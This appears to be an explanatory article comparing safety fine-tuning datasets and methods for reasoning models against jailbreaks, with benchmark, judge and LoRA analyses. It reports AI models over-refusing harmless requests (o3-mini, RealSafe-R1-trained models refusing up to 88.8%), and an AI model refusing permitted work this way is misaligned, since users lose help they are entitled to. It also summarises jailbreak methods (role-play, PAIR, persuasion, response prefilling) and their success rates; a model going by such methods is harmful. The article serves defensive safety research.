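# Which safety fine-tuning datasets best protect reasoning models against jailbreaks

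## Reasoning models, jailbreaks and safety fine-tuning

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 made these models widely known in 2024 and 2025. The reasoning text, or trace, appears between special markers in the model's output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) can read the trace, but companies that sell access to their models usually hide it.

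Many reasoning models answer harmful requests they should refuse, especially when the user disguises the request. Researchers therefore often train a model further on a dataset of harmful requests paired with good refusals, which is called safety fine-tuning. Several such datasets exist, and they differ in how well they protect the model and how much they reduce its reasoning ability and ordinary helpfulness.

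### How reasoning training affects safety

Developers make reasoning models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt (in mathematics, by checking the final answer), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek built R1 largely this way. In distillation, which takes less compute, a strong model (the teacher) writes reasoning traces and answers for a large set of problems, and a smaller model (the student) learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for a family of smaller models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. These R1-Distill models are used throughout the research on safety datasets because they are free, small enough for a university lab, and relatively unsafe.

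The student has often had safety training already, and distillation can undo part of it. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with Llama 3.3, the model it started from. On AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0%. On a test of requests to misuse a code interpreter, it fell from 70.4% to 43.2%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop in safety for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Appending leading text to harmful requests succeeded as an attack 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% after. However, the undistilled model in that comparison was Llama 3.1 rather than 3.3, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two releases.

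Zhou and colleagues suspect that the R1 models are less safe because R1 had too little safety training and distillation weakened the safety training Llama already had. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. The point at which a model refuses may also matter. An ordinary chat model usually refuses in its first words. An R1 model refuses if its reasoning trace includes a judgment that the request is unsafe, and answers if safety never comes up in the trace. Safety training that mainly shaped the opening words of a response might therefore not carry over to a model that begins with a long reasoning trace. This explanation is plausible, but none of these comparisons tests it directly.

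Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because thinking can be switched on or off without changing the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave both modes the same 1,636 harmful prompts at four model sizes. A separate AI model labelled each final answer safe or unsafe.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Significant difference? |
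|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | No (p = 0.0535) |

The rate rose at every size, but the increase was modest compared with the differences between sizes, and at 8 billion parameters it could be due to chance. Latif and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe if either the trace or the answer contained harmful help. By that measure, the increase ranged from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points and was significant at all four sizes. Part of this increase comes from the measure itself, because with thinking off there is no trace that could contain harmful help.

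The same researchers followed OLMo 3, a model family whose developers released the intermediate stages of training. Its chat and reasoning branches start from the same pretrained model. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories, 39.0% of the pretrained model's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% at the end of the chat branch and 7.6% at the end of the reasoning branch. The two branches were trained on different data, so the difference between them can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

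Li and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models from thirteen families, and the three safest were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. The R1-Distill family was among the three weakest. They scored each model by its worst result across several attacks, including one in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response. Reasoning helps a great deal against this attack because the trace lets the model change course. Under the strongest version, on one benchmark, none of GPT-OSS-120B's responses were unsafe with full reasoning, but 35.2% were unsafe when its reasoning was cut short.

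Without that kind of attack, the 32-model study's results mostly match those of the Qwen3 comparison. On SORRY-Bench, thinking raised Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe responses from 7.0% to 21.9%, counting reasoning traces as well as answers, but lowered GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 14.9% to 12.3%. Whether thinking raises or lowers the rate seems to depend on the model and the attack, and probably on how much safety work the developer did.

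### Safety fine-tuning, refusal and over-refusal

Most of the datasets work through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. For a prompt x and a response made up of word pieces y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, training lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the next piece given everything before it. In a reasoning model the response can include the trace, so the dataset can also teach the model how to think about a harmful request on the way to refusing it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested 13 reasoning models, found that their safety lagged behind their reasoning, and released what they describe as the first safety dataset with traces. Many later studies train only a low-rank adapter, a small addition to weights that otherwise stay frozen. The natural comparison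 is with the base model, meaning the reasoning model as it stood before the safety fine-tuning.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *ThinkSafe* that a model that complies with harmful requests can still have the knowledge needed to recognise them, but that its habit of following instructions masks that knowledge. This would help to explain how a dataset of a thousand examples could have a large effect, since fine-tuning would mostly have to bring out knowledge the model already has. Such a dataset would then do less for a model that never had any safety training.

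Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Zhou and colleagues measured it on 250 harmless prompts from the XSTest benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini, by far the safest model in their comparison, also over-refused the most, declining 7.2% of the prompts compared with 3.2% for R1. Some of the failures were silly. When asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model replied that it had no access to internal company information, and o3-mini refused 36% of questions about the private details of fictional people.

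A low rate of harmful responses means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. Researchers also check for a "safety tax", a loss of reasoning ability caused by the safety training.

### Plain and disguised requests

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) distinguish a forbidden prompt, which asks for something harmful outright, from a jailbroken prompt, which is the same request after an attacker has reworked it. The attacker might put the request inside a role-play, add instructions that discourage refusal, encode the text, or attach a string found by automated search. Of the 56 techniques Li and colleagues examined, role-play, injected instructions and automated search worked best on recent models.

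A model's refusal of a plain request is weak evidence that it will refuse a disguised version. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles. The small chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in the most effective style. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, fulfilled 23.2% and 58.5%, respectively.

Safety datasets can also reduce harmful responses to plain requests much more than to disguised ones. STAR-1 is a set of 1,000 training examples with traces written by a larger model. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on it, harmful responses fell from 36.1% to 7.7% on plain requests, but only from 51.1% to 46.6% on disguised ones. The effect on disguised requests varied by model. On the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, STAR-1 cut harmful responses to them from 49.7% to 17.6%.

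### Benchmarks and judges

The same few benchmarks recur in most of the studies. Four concern safety and three concern reasoning.

| Benchmark | What it contains | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 313 plainly worded harmful requests in six categories; some studies add jailbreaks | Few harmful responses |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in seven categories such as cybercrime and misinformation | Few harmful responses |
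| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests in disguise | Few harmful responses, which suggests some resistance to jailbreaks |
| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that can look risky, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast | Few refusals of the harmless requests |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | High accuracy |
| AIME | 30 problems from one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, often 2024 | High accuracy, though one problem is worth 3.3 points |
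| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | High accuracy; guessing gives about 25% |

WildJailbreak, introduced in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), is also a source of training data. Ai2, the American research institute that released it, puts the training set at 262,000 examples. These include plain and disguised requests, some of which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A model fine-tuned on WildJailbreak prompts has therefore trained on data similar to one of the tests used to evaluate it.

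On the safety benchmarks, a judge, usually another language model, labels each response. The share labelled unsafe is the harmful-response rate. When the prompts are jailbreaks, researchers call it the attack success rate, which *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines as the percentage of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour. Some papers instead report the defence rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

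StrongREJECT needs some care, because the name covers both a set of prompts and a way of scoring. The scorer designed by Souly and colleagues gives each response

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A response that cheerfully agrees to help and then offers nothing usable scores near zero. Lee and colleagues use the prompts without the scorer. They have Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, label each response and report the percentage it labels harmful, with a second classifier, WildGuard, to detect refusals on XSTest. Li and colleagues use a version with 11,573 jailbroken prompts. Three papers can each report a StrongREJECT result and have measured three different things.

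Safety scores depend heavily on the judge. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 responses and found that searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own scorer was off by about 0.01 on average. Two plausible judges can also rank models differently. When Latif and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B looked slightly less safe than three commercial models, but it looked safer than all three under the benchmark's own judge.

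Reasoning models add another problem because a long trace can use up the allowed length before any answer appears. In the same audit, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, produced a recorded answer to only 63.8% of one set of prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, even though the completed answers would be no safer.

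## How the main safety datasets are made

Research on the safety of reasoning models often uses five public datasets, all released in 2025: DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1, RealSafe-R1 and R1-ACT. Each pairs requests with responses that a model is trained to reproduce. The datasets differ in the source of the responses, the content of the reasoning traces and whether any of the requests are harmless. Comparisons often also include two methods from the same year, SafePath and SafeKey, although their main contribution is a change to the training procedure.

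Suppose a user asks how to read a flatmate's private messages without her finding out. All seven approaches push a model towards declining, but the text they teach it to write before it declines varies a great deal. The results below are those each team reported for its own models, under its own settings.

### Fixed refusals and filtered teacher traces

DirectRefusal is the simplest of the five. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took only harmful questions, with their refusals, from the existing public dataset BeaverTails-refusal and put the same one-sentence trace before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" No teacher wrote any reasoning. For the flatmate request, the model would learn to write that sentence, end the trace and politely decline, and it would learn the same trace for a request about explosives.

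Huang and colleagues trained on 1,000 of these examples. Their main test model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen. Its rate of harmful answers to BeaverTails questions fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy on AIME, GPQA and MATH-500 fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, a loss they named the safety tax. When they used 1,000 plain harmful examples from SafeChain instead, the rate of harmful answers fell only to 30.8%, but accuracy fell less, to 56.3%.

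SafeChain has long traces from a teacher. Jiang and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They drew 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, with equal numbers of plain harmful, disguised harmful, plain harmless and disguised harmless ones.
2. The 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model wrote five responses to each request.
3. Llama-Guard labelled the responses, and the researchers kept a request only if all five were safe.
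4. They picked one of the five responses at random.

The finished dataset has 40,000 examples, of which 22,112 are harmless requests.

The filter depends on Llama-Guard, whose labels matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses in a pilot test, compared with 70.2% for searching for refusal phrases. Requiring five safe responses gives some protection against the classifier's mistakes. It also removes the requests that the teacher handles unreliably, which may be the most useful ones for training a student.

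A SafeChain trace for the flatmate request might run to several paragraphs. The teacher's reasoning would cover why the user wants the messages, whether reading them is legal, and the flatmate's trust, and its answer would decline and suggest talking to her. If any of the five attempts had included a tip for getting into her phone, the dataset would not include the request.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two R1-Distill models on SafeChain and claimed that it made them moderately safer without weakening their reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, unsafe responses fell from 53.4% to 37.7% on StrongREJECT and from 51.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, barely changed, from 40.4% to 40.5%. They also fine-tuned the model on the same 40,000 requests with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older chat model that doesn't write reasoning traces.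 This reduced unsafe responses much further, to 1.9% on StrongREJECT and 2.8% on WildJailbreak, but the LiveCodeBench score dropped to 17.4%.

Huang and colleagues dispute the claim about reasoning, since training on SafeChain examples lowered s1.1-32B's accuracy on all three of their benchmarks. The choice of student model may explain some of the disagreement. On GPQA, s1.1-32B lost 7.1 percentage points, while a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, from the same family as SafeChain's teacher, lost only 1.0.

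### Traces written to a policy or an instruction

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher written guidance on what a safe response looks like, which SafeChain's teacher did not have. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 public sources, some written by people, some by models and some from templates. They then removed duplicates, near-duplicates and requests that closely resembled the test questions, which left 40,961. Removing requests similar to the test questions makes the later safety scores easier to trust.

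OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and misinformation. The researchers wrote a policy for each category, drawing on rules published by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy states an objective and explains how to respond to different kinds of request. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the policy for its category, and the model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

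The finished example omits the policy, so the student learns to produce a trace that states the relevant rule when given only the request. This approach follows deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024. For the flatmate request, the trace would point out a privacy problem, state the rule against helping people obtain someone else's personal data, and conclude that a brief refusal is appropriate.

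GPT-4o also did the filtering. It scored each response out of 10 on three criteria: whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace applied only relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was coherent and matched the answer. Only 2,368 responses scored 10 on all three, fewer than 6% of the 40,961 requests. To reach 1,000 without letting a few large sources dominate, Wang and colleagues gave each remaining example x a discard score,

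P(x) = pₛ(x) × p_c(x),

where pₛ is the share of the current examples that come from the same source and p_c is the share in the same category. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. They removed the highest-scoring example, recalculated, and repeated until 1,000 remained.

The strict scoring seems to have improved safety. Two models trained on 1,000 examples with an average score of 7.7 gave safe responses 11.9 percentage points less often than models trained on the top-scoring set.

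The 1,000 examples are all harmful requests, and models trained on them refused too many harmless ones. Wang and colleagues therefore made an optional set of harmless requests. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with a similar structure (the flatmate request might become a question about reading one's own messages on a second phone). DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o kept the 915 responses that were safe, well reasoned and fully helpful.

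Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks by 40 percentage points across five R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks fell by 1.1 points, though the change ranged from a loss of 3.0 at 7 billion parameters to a gain of 1.3 at 32 billion. With the 915 harmless examples added, two of the models answered more of the harmless XSTest requests (78.1%, up from 68.9%), but their average share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

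Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, also tried giving DeepSeek-R1 written policies, but R1 sometimes avoided a strict rule by reasoning that the request belonged to a more lenient category. They switched to requests that clearly call for refusal and gave R1 one general instruction to watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking and to refuse explicitly if a risk was obvious.

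The plain requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF and the additional jailbreaks from JailbreakV-28k, both public collections. The researchers removed every response that lacked an explicit refusal, which left 15,000 examples, about 10,000 plain and 5,000 jailbreaks. The dataset contains no harmless requests. This filter is much looser than STAR-1's, because a response with muddled reasoning passes as long as it ends in a refusal. For the flatmate request, R1 might begin by working out what the user needs, then notice that the plan depends on secrecy, and finish with an apology and an explicit refusal.

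Zhang and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with one trained on SafeChain, using the StrongREJECT scorer, on which lower scores are safer. They also applied PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewording a request until the attack succeeds, and a persuasion attack that misrepresents the purpose of the request.

| Test of the 8-billion-parameter model | Base model | SafeChain | RealSafe-R1 |
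|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT score, plain requests | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT score, PAIR | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| StrongREJECT score, persuasion attack | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Harmless XSTest requests fully refused | 6.8% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 91.3% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2024 accuracy | 50.6% | 40.5% | 50.6% |
| GPQA accuracy | 46.5% | 48.2% | 45.8% |

RealSafe-R1 did far better than SafeChain against both attacks, but it also refused more than a third of the harmless requests. Full refusals of harmless requests rose from 8.4% to 88.8% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.8% to 18.8% in the largest model. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in over-refusal "slight", which is hard to accept given these figures. They suspect that the lack of harmless training examples caused it.

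Their claim to have preserved reasoning is better supported. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over five general benchmarks rose from 54.1% to 55.1%. All of that gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. On the other four, which cover mathematics, science and programming, the average fell from 55.4% to 54.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher model they used, since the R1-Distill students had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's writing. Other researchers go further and use the student itself to produce the safety examples. ThinkSafe has the student write its own, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes having it rephrase existing ones.

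### A structured check for harm

*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) grew out of an experiment on whether reasoning models can recognise harmful requests. R1-Distill models identified them about as well as ordinary chat models did, but usually complied with them. Telling the 8-billion-parameter model to judge each request before responding cut its average compliance on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak from 82.7% to 51.0% without any training. The researchers concluded that the models' safety knowledge goes unused, and Lee and colleagues later suggested the same.

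They designed a short trace to bring in that judgment every time. It restates the request, assesses whether the request is harmful, and only then works on a solution. For a harmful request, the parts come from different places:

- **Restatement:** the first sentence of the trace that the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model wrote for SafeChain.
- **Assessment:** one sentence by GPT-4o, always starting with "I think this instruction is".
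- **Ending:** a fixed sentence stating that the request needs no further consideration.

The training examples omit the final answer because pilot experiments suggested that leaving it out did no damage. The flatmate example would therefore be about three sentences long: the user wants to read a flatmate's messages, this is harmful because it invades her privacy, and nothing more needs considering.

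The dataset has 900 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, all from SafeChain. For the harmless requests, GPT-4o explains why they are harmless, and the R1-Distill teacher then writes a solution and a full answer. Examples average 171 tokens (word pieces), compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain. The researchers trained low-rank adapters, whereas Huang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had updated all of their models' weights. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on a single graphics card.

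On that model, average compliance with harmful requests across three benchmarks fell from 79.4% to 9.8%, compared with 17.5% for STAR-1 and 72.1% for the full SafeChain dataset. Average reasoning accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.8%, but at 7 billion parameters it fell from 72.6% to 69.5%.

R1-ACT's advantage over STAR-1 came mostly from WildJailbreak, where the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 21.2% of requests after training on R1-ACT and 36.4% after training on STAR-1. R1-ACT's requests come from WildJailbreak by way of SafeChain, which may have helped it on that test. On StrongREJECT, the model complied with 4.2% of requests after training on either dataset.

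The over-refusal comparison also favours R1-ACT somewhat. The model trained on it answered 88.0% of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 78.0% for the model trained on STAR-1. However, In and colleagues list STAR-1 at 1,000 examples, which suggests that they left out its 915 harmless ones. At 14 billion parameters, the STAR-1 model still answered more of the harmless requests, 88.0% compared with 84.4%.

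### Methods that change the training procedure

The datasets above train the model to reproduce whole traces, and usually answers too. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs harmful requests from WildJailbreak with an eight-token opening cue, "Let's think about safety first", and applies the fine-tuning loss only to the cue. For the flatmate request, the training example would consist of the request and the cue. The model would have to supply the rest of the reasoning, including any refusal, from what it had learned before.

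This takes very little data. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 400 requests, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40. The 8-billion-parameter model also trained on 40 math problems with worked solutions to help preserve its reasoning, and its training took a minute and a half.

Jeung and colleagues reported that SafePath blocked 83.3% of jailbreak attempts on the 8-billion-parameter model, meaning that the average success rate of five attacks fell by 83.3%, from 52.6% to 8.8%. The PAIR attack still succeeded 26.3% of the time, down from 95.0%. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, the model solved one fewer AIME problem, and GPQA accuracy rose.

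On the same model, all five attacks succeeded less often against SafePath than against SafeChain or a direct-refusal baseline. SafePath also had the highest AIME and GPQA accuracy of the three, but the lowest MATH-500 accuracy (84.0%, compared with 86.2% for SafeChain and 86.6% for the baseline). The baseline used the same fixed trace as Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal dataset but took its refusals from a different dataset.

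The trained model sometimes repeated the cue partway through a trace, although no training example did this. It produced the cue 0.22 times per MATH-500 problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times per PAIR attack. When the researchers replaced the cue with a statement that the request was harmful, the model gave fewer harmful answers on BeaverTails (2.7% instead of 7.7%), but its MATH-500 accuracy dropped to 47.6% because it had begun to cut off its reasoning on ordinary mathematics problems.

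*SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps STAR-1's text, including the 915 harmless examples, and adds two training objectives. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues noticed that reasoning models usually begin a trace by restating the request. The next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to show whether the response will be safe. They collected 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks of a model trained on STAR-1. Given only its own restatement, the model judged the safety of the original request correctly 80.4% of the time, so the restatements often contained signs of harm that the model had not acted on.

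One added objective trains two small classifiers to predict whether a request is harmful from the model's internal activations. One classifier uses the activations for the request and restatement together, and the other uses those for the restatement alone. Training them also adjusts the model, so that its activations carry a clearer safety signal, and the researchers discard the classifiers afterwards. The other objective hides the request and trains the model to predict the key sentence from the restatement. The total loss is

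L = L_text + 0.2 L_classifier + 0.2 L_masked,

where L_text is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The two extra terms enter only after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with learning the text. For the flatmate request, the response would be identical to STAR-1's. The additions are a label marking the request as harmful and extra practice at getting from "the user wants to read a flatmate's messages" to a sentence that raises the privacy problem.

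SafeKey offers an unusually clean comparison because it also trained the same models on the same data without the extra objectives. At 8 billion parameters, the average harmful-response rate across six tests was 49.5% for the base model, 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 16.3% with SafeKey. The paper's headline reduction of 9.6 percentage points covers only the four tests that differ most from the training data, averaged over three model sizes. SafeKey also increased over-refusal at every size. At 8 billion parameters, the score for answering harmless XSTest requests fell from 82.6% to 78.2%.

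### Design choices side by side

These headline results can't be used to rank the datasets, because the papers report different harmful-response rates for the same model before any safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the rate on StrongREJECT was 26.5% in SafeKey, 40.9% in STAR-1, 53.4% in SafeChain and 75.7% in R1-ACT. Different definitions of a harmful response explain some of the variation. SafeKey counted only responses that GPT-4o gave the maximum harm score, while R1-ACT counted any compliance. But STAR-1 and SafeChain both used Llama-Guard as the judge, and their figures still differ by more than 12 points.

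The construction of the datasets is easier to compare. The sizes below come from each team's own paper.

| Dataset or method | Source of requests | What the model learns to write | Who wrote it | Filter | Examples | Harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | BeaverTails-refusal | One fixed sentence, then a refusal | Researchers (trace); source dataset (refusals) | None described | 1,000 used in training | None |
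| SafeChain | WildJailbreak | Long trace and answer | R1-Distill, 70 billion parameters | All five sampled responses safe | 40,000 | 22,112 |
| STAR-1 | 18 public sources | Trace that applies a policy, then an answer | DeepSeek-R1 | Full marks from GPT-4o, then balancing | 1,000 | None, or 915 extra |
| RealSafe-R1 | PKU-SafeRLHF and JailbreakV-28k | Trace that notices a risk, then a refusal | DeepSeek-R1 | Explicit refusals only | 15,000 | None |
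| R1-ACT | SafeChain | Restatement, harm check, fixed ending | R1-Distill and GPT-4o | None beyond SafeChain's | 1,000 | 100 |
| SafePath | WildJailbreak | Eight-token cue | Researchers | None described | 400, or 40 plus 40 mathematics problems | None, or the 40 mathematics problems |
| SafeKey | STAR-1 | Same text as STAR-1, with two added objectives | DeepSeek-R1 | Same as STAR-1 | 1,915 | 915 |

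## How a low-rank adapter changes the model

The effect of a safety dataset depends partly on whether training updates every weight or only a low-rank adapter. There is good evidence that adapters can preserve abilities that full training damages. Researchers agree less on why, and the main experiment on reasoning models did not test jailbreaks.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a matrix W with

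W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only B and A. The rank, r, is usually far smaller than d or k, and the constant α scales the correction. Researchers choose r and α before training.

At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. The adapter multiplies the input by A to get one number, then adds that multiple of B, scaled by α, to the output. It can respond to one pattern in the input and shift the output along one direction. A rank-32 adapter has 32 such row-column pairs.

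Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns trains all dk = 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter trains r(d + k) numbers, which is 8,192 (0.05% of the total) at rank 1 and 262,144 (1.6%) at rank 32. The change to the model can still be large, because the rank limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change, not the size of the change.

### Adapters and full training on reasoning models

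In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) measured how many directions full safety training uses when it changes the weights of the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Any matrix, including the change in a layer's weights, is a sum of rank-1 pieces whose strengths are its singular values. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, estimates how many pieces carry most of the change. It was between about 40 and 100 in most layers. Earlier studies had traced refusal to one or a few directions in a model's internal activations, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of these changes were unnecessary and interfered with reasoning.

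The researchers fine-tuned R1-Distill models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. Full fine-tuning ran for five passes through the data and adapter training for ten, and they evaluated the model after each pass. The adapters had rank 1 and applied only to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They used Llama-Guard-3 to judge the responses to 310 StrongREJECT requests, and tested reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP.

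Full training made the models safe but less accurate. At 7 billion parameters, the best adapter checkpoints beat the base model on every reasoning test, but their share of safe responses was about 3 percentage points lower than with full training. At 14 billion, the models with adapters were about as safe as the fully trained ones but lost a little accuracy on each test.

The comparison probably makes the adapters look somewhat better than they are. Their best checkpoint was picked from twice as many candidates, and AIME has only 30 problems. Both methods also used the same learning rate (the size of each training step), 5 × 10⁻⁵. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on chat models with a rate of 10⁻⁵ for adapters and only 10⁻⁶ for full training, because higher rates tended to make full training destroy existing abilities.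 A lower rate for full training might have narrowed the gap Xue and Mirzasoleiman found, but probably wouldn't have closed it, since Mou and colleagues still saw large losses from full training.

A more serious limitation is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested safety only on direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks. Lee and colleagues did test jailbreaks after training rank-32 adapters on DirectRefusal. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful responses fell from 63.6% to 33.6% on StrongREJECT but only from 53.2% to 50.2% on WildJailbreak. The model also refused 43.6% of harmless XSTest requests. The 8-billion-parameter model's average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.9%, so an adapter doesn't always preserve reasoning accuracy.

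In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on SafeChain for the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 88% to 63%, even though the training mix included extra reasoning examples. When Lee and colleagues trained adapters for the same model on SafeChain, accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 86.1%. Where the adapters were attached may explain part of this difference. Li, Si and colleagues attached them to every linear module, while Lee and colleagues used only two of the matrices in the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

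Li, Si and colleagues also trained rank-16 adapters using their own method, SafeReAct. They copied the model and made the copy safer by removing the weights most specific to reasoning. They then trained adapters in every fifth layer of the original model to bring its activations on harmful requests closer to the copy's, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems steady. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 87%. Harmful responses on JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, fell from 33% to 0%, compared with 27% after SafeChain training. Both methods used adapters of the same rank, so the difference must come from the data, the training objective or the layers involved.

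### Rank, modules and layers

Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied the adapter's rank on the 14-billion-parameter model to find out how small it could be. Rank 1 gave the best reasoning and safety at the end of training. Reasoning declined slightly from rank 1 to rank 8 and further at higher ranks. Safety dropped noticeably between ranks 4 and 64, but full training was safer than rank 64. They suspect that intermediate ranks are harder to optimise. Another possible explanation is the scaling factor, α/r. With α fixed at 16, it falls from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, so the higher-rank adapters may have learned more slowly.

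Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. Each MLP block in this model has three matrices. The gate and up projections each expand the list of numbers that represents a token, and the down projection shrinks their combined output back to the original size. An adapter on the up projection alone did about as well as one on the whole block, and better on the programming tests. An adapter on the down projection alone did noticeably worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman have no explanation for this.

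A further experiment used only the up-projection adapters, in 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapters in layers 17–32 gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than those in layers 5–20 or 25–40. They matched adapters in all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA but fell slightly behind on the programming tests. Because the three ranges overlap, the experiment locates the useful layers only roughly.

These findings come from one model and a dataset that uses the same reasoning trace in every example. A dataset that teaches a model to reason about a written policy might well need more than one direction per matrix. Rank 1 isn't always best for chat models either. Mou and colleagues found that very small ranks could reduce general ability more, and that rank 16 worked best for their 14-billion-parameter model.

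### A linear model of forgetting

To explain why low rank might protect reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, a single matrix that learns one linear task and then another. The first task stands for reasoning and the second for safety. Each input combines a signal, which determines the correct output, with weak noise, which should not affect it. Training on the second task starts from a matrix that is optimal for the first.

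In this system, full training makes the model forget the old task because inputs for the new task contain faint noise in the directions that the old task uses. The correct output for this noise is zero, so training eventually sets the old task's weights to zero. The error on the new task falls to zero, while the error on the old task rises to at least C, the error of a model that always outputs zero.

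An adapter has too little rank to erase everything. It uses its rank on the new task first, because that reduces the error most. Any surplus goes towards erasing the old task, starting with its strongest directions. If the new task needs rank r_new, and r is at least that large, then

error on old task ≤ C × (r − r_new) / D_old + a negligible term.

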